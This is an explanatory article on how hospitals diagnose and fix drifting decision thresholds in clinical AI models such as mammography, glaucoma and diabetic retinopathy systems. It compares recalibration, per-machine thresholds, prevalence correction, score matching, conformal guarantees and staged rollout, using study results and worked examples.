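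*Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, a paper about cancer models, supports regular monitoring and recalibration to local outcomes, but warns that local recalibration can build existing inequalities in care into the predictions. Alerts that prevent bad outcomes cause a similar problem. In the example of 1,000 patients, recalibrating on the recorded outcomes would lower the estimated risk of flagged patients from 53% to 27%. Some similar patients might then fall below the threshold and miss the treatment that had prevented bad outcomes in the flagged patients.

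The case for acting at once is that patients may be harmed while staff investigate. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a heart attack model whose probabilities are 20 times too low, so a patient with a 40% risk is told the risk is 2% and goes without preventive treatment. Nobody should leave that model in use for months while a committee looks for the cause. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that a partial understanding of the cause may justify an adjustment, and oppose recalibration only when nobody has considered the cause.

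The two positions conflict less if the hospital separates temporary protection from permanent repair. Michigan's pause in April 2020 was temporary protection, because it stopped the extra alerts without altering the model and staff could reverse it. A pause is reasonable when false alarms surge and clinicians have another way to find sick patients. It doesn't help when misses increase, so a clinician should then review the patients whom the system would otherwise clear. Temporarily lowering the threshold also makes sense if a quick check of recent confirmed cases shows that this would catch more of them with a tolerable number of extra false alarms.

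Any temporary measure changes the evidence available to investigators. A pause leaves staff with no new alerts to review, and a lower threshold leads to more patients being treated, which changes their outcomes. The hospital should keep recording the original scores in the background, along with the date of each change, so that investigators can work out which patients the old threshold would have flagged.

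## Re-setting the threshold

Once staff know why a threshold has stopped working, they can choose a lasting repair. The choice depends largely on how many recent local cases have confirmed diagnoses, because some methods need hundreds and others need none. The methods that need none can save months of waiting, but they rely on an assumption instead and can do harm if it is wrong.

### A new threshold from local cases

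The most direct method is to choose the threshold again using new patients. Staff collect recent local cases with confirmed diagnoses, run the unchanged model on them and set the threshold using a rule such as a harm ratio or a minimum sensitivity. They then test the new threshold on other local cases. This works regardless of why the scores changed, as long as future patients resemble the sample and the model still ranks them well.

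If the model's ranking of cases has deteriorated, a new threshold mostly trades one kind of error for the other. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed, 2026) reports a clear example of such deterioration in networks that looked for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, in photographs of the back of the eye. The researchers trained 45 networks, each on one of three public image collections, and tested each on the other two. The average AUC was 0.913 on held-out images from the training collection but 0.702 on the other collections.

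The researchers then took 10% of the images from each new collection (48 to 70 images), chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, and tested it on the remaining 90%. They repeated the random draw 200 times.

| | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.726 | 0.609 |
| Specificity | 0.506 | 0.670 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.616 | 0.639 |

The gain in balanced accuracy could be due to chance (its interval runs from −0.014 to 0.061). If a clinic screened 1,000 people, 30 of whom had glaucoma, the new threshold would prevent about 160 false alarms but miss three or four more cases. A clinic that considers a missed case more than about 45 times as harmful as a false alarm should prefer the old threshold.

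More local images would not have helped much. Balanced accuracy was 0.634 with 5% of the images and 0.645 with 30%. If the scores followed bell curves, an AUC of 0.702 would limit balanced accuracy to about 0.65 at the best threshold, so the new thresholds were close to that limit.

The method helped most where the old threshold was furthest off. Networks trained on one Spanish collection, ACRIMA, classified most images in another, RIM-ONE DL, as glaucoma. The new threshold raised specificity on RIM-ONE DL from 0.187 to 0.602, but sensitivity fell from 0.917 to 0.606. Some of the old thresholds had been nearly arbitrary, because 13 of the 15 networks trained on ACRIMA separated their validation images perfectly and many thresholds tied for best. Using local images at least made the results more predictable. For one type of network, the standard deviation of specificity between training runs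 fell from 0.170 to 0.008.

On a fourth collection, G1020, the AUC was about 0.5 and the new threshold did not improve balanced accuracy, which went from 0.498 to 0.496. Networks that Rahman and colleagues trained on G1020 did little better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.523. Even the cup-to-disc ratio, which doctors measure to look for glaucoma, barely differed between the images labelled glaucoma and those labelled normal. The labels may therefore be part of the problem, and changing the threshold cannot correct them.

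*CalibCause* (Sulman, Jamil and colleagues, 2026), a study of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, had more success. The study graded the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Its models give each grade a probability, and the usual rule picks the most probable grade. The researchers instead averaged the grades, weighted by those probabilities, and fitted four cut-points to divide the averages into five grades. For example, if a model gives 45% to grade 0, 25% to grade 1 and 30% to grade 2, the usual rule picks grade 0. The weighted average is 0.85, so a cut-point of 0.7 between grades 0 and 1 would put the patient in grade 1.

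They fitted the cut-points on 200 labelled images from EyePACS, an American screening collection that the models had not seen in training. The table shows agreement with the human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises each error by the square of its distance from the human grade.

| Model | Usual rule | Cut-points from 200 local images |
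|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.524 | 0.597 |
| Version trained without image-quality labels | 0.533 | 0.621 |
| Plain network | 0.547 | 0.565 |

A full model trained partly on EyePACS scored 0.746, so the new cut-points recovered about a third of the full model's loss. The same refitting raised that model's score by only 0.011, which suggests that most of the gain at the new site did not come from the change of rule. The plain network gained 0.018, less than the typical variation between samples of 200 images (0.023). A hospital can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another, even on the same images.

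Sulman and colleagues attribute the gain to differences in where graders draw the line between grades. But new cut-points would also correct for a camera that shifted the model's scores, and the experiment can't tell which cause was responsible. If it was the camera, new cut-points restore the intended meaning of each grade. If it was the graders, they make the system copy local grading habits, so the hospital should use them only if it wants those habits to be the standard.

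### One threshold per machine or software version

When the change affects only some equipment, staff can group the cases by machine and software version and choose a threshold for each group, because a single new threshold for the whole site would suit none of the machines well. This requires enough confirmed cancers in every group and a reliable record of which machine and version produced each image.

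*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial system, Mia, on 55,916 screening examinations from the Grampian region of Scotland. Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.95. But its developer had set the threshold using images from other mammography machines, and at that threshold Mia would have recalled nearly half of the women.

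The researchers gave the developer 16,204 examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, to choose a local threshold. When they applied it month by month, the AI's recall rate jumped at a different date on each of four machines. According to the image files, the manufacturer had upgraded the machines' software on those dates. Monthly recall rates rose roughly threefold, from 8–13% before the upgrade to 24–39% after it. The recall rates of the women's own radiologists showed no such change.

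The developer then set one threshold for each software version, 0.271 before the upgrade and 0.432 after it. On the 45,444 examinations not used for tuning, the results were:

| | Original threshold | One threshold per software version |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) |
| Cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 | 277 |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% |

With the new thresholds, the system detected 21 fewer cancers and avoided about 16,000 recalls, or roughly 760 recalls for each additional cancer missed. Few screening programmes would refuse that trade-off. The recall rate was still above the 9% that the British service accepts, so de Vries and colleagues suggest using the system together with human readers.

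The Scottish study also shows the main weakness of this method, which is that the collection of cancer cases has to start again from zero after an upgrade. The developer had so few cases from the new software version that the researchers had to supply 35 more from one of the machines. De Vries and colleagues doubt that many centres could gather enough data or have the technical skill to do this themselves, and propose national datasets for setting thresholds.

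Setting a separate threshold for each make of machine may also fail to bring every make up to standard. In the Swiss programme, Blum and colleagues replaced the single threshold of 23 with 37 for Siemens machines, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. The share of mammograms flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%. On Philips machines, the single threshold had missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists found at screening, and the lower threshold still missed eight. On Siemens machines, the higher threshold missed two cancers that the old one had caught.

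Even these figures may be too favourable, because Blum and colleagues chose and evaluated the thresholds on the same mammograms. There were too few cancers to split into separate sets. They therefore suggest that a programme may have to stop using the software on some machines.

That may be right for Philips machines, but using the Youden index to set the thresholds also contributed to the eight misses. Three quarters of all Philips mammograms scored 6 or less, so a threshold of 7 would flag at most a quarter of them, about the same share as the single threshold had flagged on Siemens machines. It might catch several of the eight missed cancers. The programme should check how many before withdrawing the software, since a low alert rate leaves room to lower the threshold.

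Using several thresholds also makes the scores harder to interpret. A radiologist who sees a score of 20 would have to remember that it is above the threshold on one machine and well below it on another. Blum and colleagues worry that low scores on Philips images could lead radiologists to dismiss real findings. Showing radiologists only whether an image exceeded the threshold for its machine would avoid part of the problem.

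### Correcting for a change in prevalence

If a disease has become more common but looks the same, the hospital doesn't need a new set of labelled cases. It can keep the threshold it derived from harms and correct each probability by Bayes' rule, multiplying the patient's old odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. Suppose pneumonia rises from 1% of patients in summer to 3% in winter, so the ratio is about 3.06. A model tuned in summer gives a winter patient a 5% probability, or odds of 0.053. The corrected odds are 0.161, which is a probability of 13.9%. If the hospital treats anyone with at least a 10% risk, this patient now qualifies. Alternatively, staff can leave the probabilities uncorrected and lower the threshold from 10% to 3.5%, which gives the same decisions.

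The correction can be large. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a score of 1 is equally common among sick and well patients, so a patient with that score has a risk equal to the prevalence. If 2% of patients are sick, a threshold of 1 corresponds to a 2% risk. If prevalence rises to 10%, a score of only 0.15 corresponds to a 2% risk, and a hospital that still wants to act at 2% would have to lower its threshold to 0.15. Sensitivity would rise from 84% to 97%, and specificity would fall from 84% to 56%. Few hospitals could handle so many alerts, but the threshold on an uncorrected score should still go down when a disease becomes more common.

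The correction needs the new prevalence, which nobody may know until diagnoses arrive. Statisticians have found two main ways to estimate it from the model's outputs alone. An invented clinic can illustrate both. In the old data, 180 of 1,800 patients (10%) were sick, and the model gave only two probabilities:

| Model's probability | Patients | Sick | Well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 120 | 180 |
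| 4% | 1,500 | 60 | 1,440 |

At a new clinic, 500 of 1,800 patients receive the 40% probability. Nobody yet knows who is sick.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, estimate the prevalence by repeated correction. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the method, which starts with the old prevalence, corrects every patient's probability by Bayes' rule, and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new prevalence. It then corrects the original probabilities again using that estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. At the invented clinic, the estimates begin 10%, 14%, 18%, 21%, 24% and eventually settle at 30%.

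According to *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), this procedure finds the true prevalence if only the prevalence has changed. It also works if the scores of sick and well patients change, as long as each score remains as strong evidence of disease as it was before.

The procedure's weakness is that it uses the model's probabilities without checking them. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that the model has to be fully calibrated and reasonably accurate, and that later papers rarely mention the need for accuracy. The 2019 paper shows that temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, can leave a model miscalibrated. This method adjusts all of a model's outputs with a single number, and on a standard photograph collection it left the average prediction for each class different from that class's true share. The repeated correction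 would treat such an error as a change in prevalence.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, avoid the need for calibrated probabilities. Their method uses only the alert rate and the error rates measured on the old data. For two classes it reduces to

π_new = (alert rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

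where the false positive rate is 1 − specificity. If the invented clinic flags everyone with a 40% probability, its old sensitivity is 120 of 180 (66.7%) and its false positive rate is 180 of 1,620 (11.1%). The new alert rate is 500 of 1,800 (27.8%). The formula gives (27.8 − 11.1) ÷ (66.7 − 11.1), or 30%, the same answer as before.

With more than two diagnoses, the same idea means solving a set of linear equations. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, if three conditions hold. Each disease must look the same in the new data as in the old, the model must be able to tell the diagnoses apart, and every disease in the new data must also have been in the old data, so the method fails if a new disease appears.

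The formula still works with a weak model, but the estimated prevalence is imprecise because the formula divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate, which is small. For the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan, that difference was about 0.16, so an error of one percentage point in the alert rate would become an error of about six points in the estimated prevalence.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* builds this kind of correction into a complete workflow and tests it on the 30 imaging tasks mentioned earlier. The hospital estimates its own prevalence, reweights the old cases to match it, refits the mapping from scores to probabilities on those cases, and applies a decision rule based on how serious each type of error is. The workflow needs no new labelled images. A related journal article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image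 analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), says that researchers still often overlook how these shifts affect algorithms in use.

Most hospitals would find it useful to check either calculation against an outside estimate of prevalence from laboratory reports or a disease registry. Both calculations assume that sick and well patients score as they did before, and staff may not be able to tell from the new scores alone that a scanner has changed.

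### Matching scores without diagnoses

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) make the opposite assumption, that the patients are the same and the equipment has changed. Several of them worked for Mia's developer, whose software had needed new thresholds in Scotland.

Their method converts each new score into the old score with the same rank. If a score of 0.30 is higher than 90% of the scores from the new scanner, the method replaces it with the score that was higher than 90% on the old scanner. In symbols, let F(s) be the share of the new scanner's scores at or below s, and G(s) the same share for the old scanner. Then

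matched score = G⁻¹(F(s))

Staff record the distribution of scores on the old scanner and on the new one, then fit a series of straight lines that convert new scores to the old scale. They convert each new score before comparing it with the old threshold. The conversion keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC stays the same.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a network on mammograms and set its threshold on images from a Hologic machine, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then tested it on images from three other makes of machine. The table gives the Youden index before and after matching.

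| Machine | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The improvement on the Giotto machine is large for a method that uses no diagnoses. Matching also brought sensitivity and specificity back into balance on the other two machines, but the Youden index did not improve there because it changes little when the threshold moves slightly near the index's peak. In the bell-curve model, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.75 cuts specificity from 84% to 77% but lowers the index only from 0.68 to 0.67. A programme that had planned its staffing around a specificity of 84% would have more false alarms to handle than it expected.

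Matching also preserved the meaning of the scores better than a new threshold could. It reduced the average calibration error of the Giotto scores from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the Hologic machine. That would help with the Swiss problem of one score meaning different things on different machines.

The method gave good results with images from about 250 women on the new scanner, and more stable results with 500. Many screening sites see 500 women within days, so they could correct their scores long before confirming even a handful of cancers. In a simulated software upgrade that made images sharper, matching on the previous two weeks of images quickly restored the balance. With a sample of 250 women, however, a recall rate of 13% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

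Matching the new scanner's alert rate to the old one's assumes that the share of sick patients hasn't changed. If that share has risen, matching makes the system miss sick patients it would otherwise have caught. Suppose prevalence in the bell-curve model rises from 2% to 10%. At a threshold of 1, the alert rate should rise from 17% to 23%. Matching brings it back to 17%, which has the same effect as raising the threshold to about 1.25, and sensitivity falls from 84% to 77%. Among 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them sick, the system would miss 227 sick patients instead of 159.

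A scanner that adds 0.2 to every score would also raise the alert rate to about 23%, even if the patients had not changed. The table shows the results of three responses to that rise. The last response estimates prevalence with the formula from Lipton and colleagues, which gives about 10% in both cases, and keeps the hospital's 2% risk threshold.

| True cause | Do nothing | Match the scores | Correct for a prevalence of 10% |
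|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence rose to 10% | Sensitivity 84%, specificity 84% | Sensitivity 77%, specificity 89% | Sensitivity 97%, specificity 56% |
| Scanner adds 0.2 | Sensitivity 88%, specificity 79% | Sensitivity 84%, specificity 84% | Sensitivity 98%, specificity 49% |

Matching sets the threshold exactly right for the new scanner but moves it the wrong way in the outbreak. The prevalence correction is right for the outbreak, but with the new scanner it would adjust for a nonexistent epidemic and flag half of the well patients. In both cases, leaving the threshold unchanged is safer than applying the wrong correction. The hospital can't distinguish the two causes from the alert rate alone, so it needs other evidence, such as the date of an upgrade or a rise confined to one machine.

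Roschewitz and colleagues say nobody should use the method to correct scores automatically when the cause of a change is unknown. They suggest waiting a few days so that people can look for other causes. If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can resample the old cases to that prevalence before matching. In the outbreak example, the two distributions would then be identical, so matching would not change the scores.

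The method also assumes that the AUC has not fallen. If a new scanner blurs small tumours, matching will restore the alert rate, but the model will still miss those tumours. Because matching keeps the alert rate constant, the rate no longer works as a warning sign. A hospital that uses matching should therefore monitor the original scores as well as the matched ones.

### Recalibrating the probabilities

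Sometimes a model's probabilities are wrong by different amounts at different levels of risk. A single correction for prevalence doesn't fix this, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Recalibration usually fits two numbers, a and b, to local cases with known outcomes:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The number a raises or lowers all the risks, and b spreads them out or draws them together. Suppose local outcomes give a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. A patient's probability of 5% then becomes 13.5%, while a probability of 90% stays at about 90%. The hospital can keep a harm-based threshold of 10%, which corresponds to an old probability of about 3.3%.

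Temperature scaling, the single-number method that can distort the prevalence estimate, adjusts only b and keeps a at zero, so it can't correct a model that overestimates every patient's risk. Sulman and colleagues compared it with vector scaling, which fits a separate offset and multiplier for each grade of retinopathy. Across five models, the average calibration error was 0.17 to 0.27 without correction, 0.055 to 0.149 with temperature scaling and 0.025 to 0.036 with vector scaling. But they measured this on new images from the same collections, and a correction fitted on one hospital's patients may not suit another's.

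When b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so recalibrating with a fixed threshold changes decisions exactly as moving the threshold would. Unlike moving the threshold, recalibration also makes the probabilities meaningful again, which matters if clinicians see them or if different treatments have different thresholds. It needs enough sick and well patients across the range of scores, particularly near the threshold, and outcomes that treatment hasn't altered. It fails if an input has changed meaning, as family history did in the prostate cancer example.

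### Thresholds with a guarantee

All of these methods produce a best estimate, which may be too optimistic. Conformal methods add a safety margin. They use labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the average rate of a chosen error below a limit, provided future cases come from the same population.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied this to medical summaries written by language models. A second model scores how well the patient's record supports each sentence in the summary, and the system flags sentences at or below a threshold for a clinician to check. An error means that a summary contains at least one unsupported sentence that nobody flagged. With n labelled documents and a limit α, the threshold must satisfy

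(n × observed error rate + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 documents and a limit of 15%, the observed rate can be at most 14%. The formula in effect adds one more document and counts it as an error.

A separate part of CARE looks for important facts that the summary left out. It uses two thresholds, one for how important a sentence in the record is and one for how likely the summary is to have omitted it. The system tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from most to least cautious, and stops at the first pair it can't show to be safe with 95% confidence. With a 15% limit, this requires at least 19 labelled documents.

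On five collections of documents, the average error rates stayed within the 15% limit, ranging from 5.7% to 12.8% for unsupported sentences and from 2.0% to 10.4% for omissions. Bedi and colleagues then deliberately violated the method's main assumption by applying omission thresholds tuned on one collection to another. The error rate stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers. It reached 15.5% in the other, which applied thresholds tuned on one hospital system's discharge summaries to summaries of hospital stays in Boston.

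This is encouraging, but much of the success came from thresholds that were so cautious on their original collections that they could tolerate a good deal of change. The check for unsupported sentences had less margin. When the researchers tuned it on short discharge summaries and applied it to long ones, the error rate reached 17.5%. A long summary has more sentences, and missing a single unsupported one counts as an error. Bedi and colleagues conclude that a hospital should retune the thresholds on its own documents.

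A guarantee also doesn't cap the amount of work. With one small scoring model, the system met its limit by flagging every sentence in every summary. On the three collections of longer documents, the omission check flagged 62% to 72% of the record for clinicians to reread. The guarantee covers only the average across documents, so the error rate can still be much higher for a rare kind of patient.

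The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Another language model, GPT-5, labelled the documents used for tuning. In a small sample of doctor-patient conversations, the omission error rate was 3.3% when measured against GPT-5's labels, 6.7% against one clinician's and 21.0% against another's.

When the researchers tuned the importance threshold alone and then added an untuned filter for facts that the summary seemed to cover, omission errors rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%. A hospital that re-sets the threshold of any alert system and then adds a rule to silence some alerts may lose its intended sensitivity in the same way, so it should choose the threshold with that rule already in place.

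### Retraining and withdrawal

If the best threshold on local cases still misses too many patients or raises too many false alarms, the model has to change. Retraining can help, but adding data isn't always enough. In the glaucoma study, networks trained on two collections did no better on the third than networks trained on one (AUC 0.695 against 0.702). Changing the images' colours helped more. Rahman and colleagues retrained the networks after adjusting each image's colours to match the average of the training images, and the AUC on other collections rose to 0.755. Varying the colours at random during training gave 0.754. Both were still far below the original networks' AUC of 0.913 on the collections they were trained on.

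A retrained model gives new scores, so the old threshold no longer applies and the hospital has to choose a new one from scratch. Until a better model arrives, the hospital can withdraw the system where it fails and keep it elsewhere. If the ranking has failed on one make of scanner, clinicians can read images from those scanners without the system and keep using it for the rest. If the system misses a new form of disease, it may still be useful for finding the old form, as long as nobody treats a low score as a reason to send a patient home.

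The table matches each cause to a method. "Labelled" means that the hospital knows the confirmed diagnosis.

| Cause | Method | Local data needed | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold never suited local patients, but the ranking is good | New threshold from local cases | Labelled cases, plus others for testing | The sample is too small or unlike future patients |
| A new machine or software version moved the scores | Threshold for each machine and version | Labelled cases from each | Too few cancers since the change |
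| The same, before diagnoses arrive | Match the new scores to the old | A few hundred unlabelled cases from each machine | Prevalence or the ranking has also changed |
| The disease became more or less common | Correct the odds and keep the harm-based threshold | A prevalence estimate, from outside or from unlabelled scores | The disease looks different, or the equipment has also changed |
| The probabilities are wrong by different amounts at different risks | Recalibration | Labelled cases across the range of scores | One input has changed its meaning |
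| The hospital needs a limit on one kind of error | Conformal threshold | Labelled cases from the same population as future patients | The population changes, or the labels are poor |
| The definition of the disease changed | Relabel the cases before judging the threshold | Old and new cases under one definition | Reviewers can't agree on the definition |
| An input changed its meaning | Restore the input, or retrain | Records from before and after the change | Nobody can identify the input |
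| The score doesn't respond to a new form of disease | Retrain, and don't use low scores to rule out disease | Labelled cases of the new form | Too few such cases exist |
| The ranking failed on one machine or in one group | Withdraw the system there, then retrain | Labelled cases from that machine or group | Clinicians have no other way to find the sick patients |

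## Approving and introducing a changed threshold

Before a newly calculated threshold affects patients, the hospital has to write down what it should achieve, check it on cases not used to choose it, and run it without showing staff the results. The hospital can then introduce the threshold in stages, provided it can reverse the change. Google's mammography system went through part of this process in London, and its threshold turned out to be wrong even though the model still ranked women well by likelihood of cancer.

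### Google's mammography system in London

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a panel settles disagreements. Google's system would replace the second reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), describes a trial of the system at 12 sites of two London screening services. The system ran silently, so its output did not affect anyone's care.

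The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service using mammograms from about 2016. The trial began in late November 2023. After about two weeks, the system was recalling two to three times as many women as the first human reader, so the researchers raised both thresholds. They aimed for an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
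|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, changed threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Gap after the change | 2.0 points | 5.3 points |

Service 2 missed the target by 3.3 percentage points, or about 120 of the 3,726 women it screened after the change. Service 1 met the limit exactly, but only because its human readers had started recalling more women. Their recall rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7%, which raised the limit from 5.8% to 6.7%. Under the earlier limit, the system's recalls would have been about 17 women too many.

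The per-breast AUC was 0.98 in both the older data and the London data. The model still distinguished breasts with cancer from healthy ones, so the problem was the original thresholds.

The older data had already shown that the system's recall rate differed between machines. It recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The combined rate was still just 6.6%, because 77,840 women had been imaged on the older machine and only 4,692 on the newer one. If a service replaced all its old machines, its AI recall rate could therefore rise by more than four points with no change in its patients.

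Kelly and colleagues name the newer machine as one likely cause of the London results, along with a different mix of women and stricter human readers. Stricter readers would widen the gap between human and AI, but they couldn't raise the AI's own recall rate. Before the trial began, it would have been easy to compare the machines in use in 2023 with those in the tuning data.

### What the recall rate leaves out

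The researchers relied on the recall rate because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. The recall rate is a good measure of workload, but almost all the women recalled are healthy. Only 73 of the 9,266 women in the trial (0.8%) had a cancer that screening detected. If the changed threshold had missed all 73, the recall rate would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. In a service that screens 400 women a week, chance alone can move a weekly recall rate near 7% by about 2.5 points in either direction.

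Counting the cancers directly would also have left the system's sensitivity uncertain. If the system had flagged 66 of the 73, its measured sensitivity would have been 90%, with a 95% interval from roughly 81% to 96%. Service 1 had only 23 cancers, and if the system had flagged 21 of them, the interval would have run from 72% to 99%. The trial also split these cancers between two thresholds, leaving about 18 for each threshold at each service.

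Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the cancer rate in their own trial, finding that many cancers would take 19,000 to 25,000 examinations.

The 73 cancers also exclude any that only the AI spotted. The system ran silently, so its alerts never led to a recall, and a cancer that only it flagged counted as a false alarm. In the older data, with 39 months of follow-up, the system flagged about a quarter of the cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one, or roughly 280 of 115,973 women. At the same rate, about 22 of the apparent false alarms in London would have been real cancers. Raising the thresholds may have removed some of those alerts, but the trial's three months of follow-up were too short to show whether it did.

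Counting cancers that appeared later lowered the measured sensitivity in the older data from 91.3% to 54.1%. Doing so also greatly lowered the measured sensitivity in the Swedish study described earlier.

### Writing the rules first

A hospital should set its target before it sees any results, because a recall rate of 10.0% against a limit of 6.7% is easy to excuse afterwards. It should also set limits on both missed cancers and false alarms. If the recall rate is the only target, any increase in the threshold will look like an improvement, however many cancers are missed.

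The example below shows what a screening programme might write down. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for the change | Scores rose on the day two sites installed new machines |
| Target | AI recall rate of at most 7%, fixed for the whole trial |
| Sensitivity floor | At least 90% of screen-detected cancers, with the lower end of the 95% interval no lower than 85% |
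| Key subgroups | Each make of machine, women with dense breasts, and invasive cancers |
| Data for choosing | Confirmed cases from the new machines, January to June |
| Data for checking | Different women, July to December |
| Fallback | Two human readers |
| Decision | Named people from the hospital and the manufacturer |

A fixed limit on the recall rate avoids the problem at Service 1, where the target changed with the human readers. By the earlier calculation, the checking data must include about 200 cancers to test the floor in this example.

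If staff try several thresholds on the checking cases and keep the best, those cases have become tuning data, and the programme needs new cases for checking.

Comparing two thresholds is simpler than comparing two models. Because the model hasn't changed, decisions change only for patients who score between the old threshold and the new one, and staff can list them all. If a programme raises its threshold and 2% of women lose their alert, that is 200 women in every 10,000, few enough for specialists to review individually.

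Finding no cancer among them is reassuring only if the sample contained enough cancers. If the change loses none of 73 cancers, the true loss could still be about 4% (the upper 95% limit). If it loses none of 23, the true loss could be 12%.

Subgroups with little evidence need a separate rule. Kelly and colleagues required the AI's sensitivity to be no more than five points below the first reader's, and two subgroups failed. One was women from the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods. The AI's measured sensitivity was seven points higher in this group, but there were so few cancers that the interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. The other was women of mixed ethnicity, with only 21 cancers.

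Treating these failures as proof of harm would block almost any change, while ignoring them would make the floor meaningless for small groups. A reasonable compromise is the rule suggested earlier for dangerous subtypes, which blocks a system only if the whole interval is too low. If the result for a group is in doubt, the programme can keep two human readers for that group while it collects more cases.

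### Silent running and staged introduction

Silent running tests the threshold on current patients and equipment without risk to the patients. A programme needs about 2,500 women to estimate a recall rate near 7% to within one percentage point. It should apply the old and new thresholds to the same scores, so that a change in the patients doesn't look like an effect of the new threshold.

Silent running also exposes practical problems. In London, the national screening software could not record the AI's results automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI didn't provide. The AI could not process some women's images, including those of women with breast implants, so the services would still need a second human reader for them.

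What silent running cannot show is how staff will respond to the alerts. For that, the programme has to let the output affect care, preferably a little at a time:

| Stage | Role of the output | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | None | Recall rate within the limit, and review of every patient whose decision changes |
| One site, as an extra reader | Can add a case for the panel, but cannot remove one | The panel can handle the added cases |
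| One site, as the second reader | Replaces one human reading | No unexplained rise in cancers the AI failed to flag |
| Other sites with the same equipment | As at the first site | Recall rate within the limit at each site |

The second stage protects patients from misses while the programme learns about false alarms. It also lets doctors investigate cancers that only the AI flags, which are counted as errors during silent running.

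The panel's workload needs its own limit. When Kelly and colleagues modelled the AI as second reader on the older data, total reading time fell by 32%, but the panel had 60% more readings. They assumed that each panel reading takes as long as five ordinary ones. For the London trial, they capped the share of cases going to the panel at 2.5 times the usual level.

The programme should also keep the old version ready to restore. If only the threshold has changed, staff just restore one number. If the manufacturer has also updated the model, they have to restore the model and threshold together. The old version isn't always a safe fallback, though. If a new scanner made the old threshold fail, restoring it would bring the failure back, so the programme should return to human readers instead.

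Each log entry should give the date and time, the old and new thresholds, the model version, the machines affected, the reason, the evidence and the people who approved the change. The programme should also store each patient's original score, so that anyone investigating a missed cancer three years later can tell whether the previous threshold would have flagged it.

### A middle range for human readers

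A programme can also use two thresholds instead of one. The system clears patients below the lower one, acts on those above the upper one, and sends everyone in between to a person. In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) call their version of this method the Safety-Aware ROC.

Clinicians first choose how reliable the automatic decisions must be. Let α⁺ be the required share of sick patients among those above the upper limit, and α⁻ the required share of well patients among those below the lower limit. The method then tries every score in a set of confirmed cases:

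upper limit = lowest t at which (sick patients scoring t or more) ÷ (all patients scoring t or more) ≥ α⁺

lower limit = highest t at which (well patients scoring below t) ÷ (all patients scoring below t) ≥ α⁻

Kim and colleagues applied this to two commercial mammography systems, with AUCs of 0.928 and 0.882, on 1,000 cases. When they required every cleared case to be free of cancer, the system with the lower AUC cleared 290 cases and the other only 167. At that setting the lower limit depends on the lowest-scoring cancer, so a system that ranks the other cases better can still clear fewer of them if it gives one cancer a very low score.

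This also makes a 100% sensitivity limit unreliable. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) set its lower threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring cancer in a test set, which would have spared radiologists 43.8% of examinations without missing a cancer. Choosing the threshold this way guarantees no misses only in that test set. If a test set has 100 cancers and future cancers are similar, each new one has about a 1% chance of scoring below all of them.

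Limits based on these percentages also depend heavily on prevalence. In the comparison of the two commercial systems, 40% of the cases had cancer. If 95% of the cases above an upper limit in that set had cancer, only about 21% would have it at a screening prevalence of 0.9%, assuming that women with and without cancer score as before. The requirement for the lower limit, by contrast, becomes too easy to meet at low prevalence. A programme that cleared all 10,000 women it screened, 90 of them with cancer, would be correct 99.1% of the time and so would satisfy a 99% requirement. A screening programme should instead cap the share of all cancers that fall below the lower limit.

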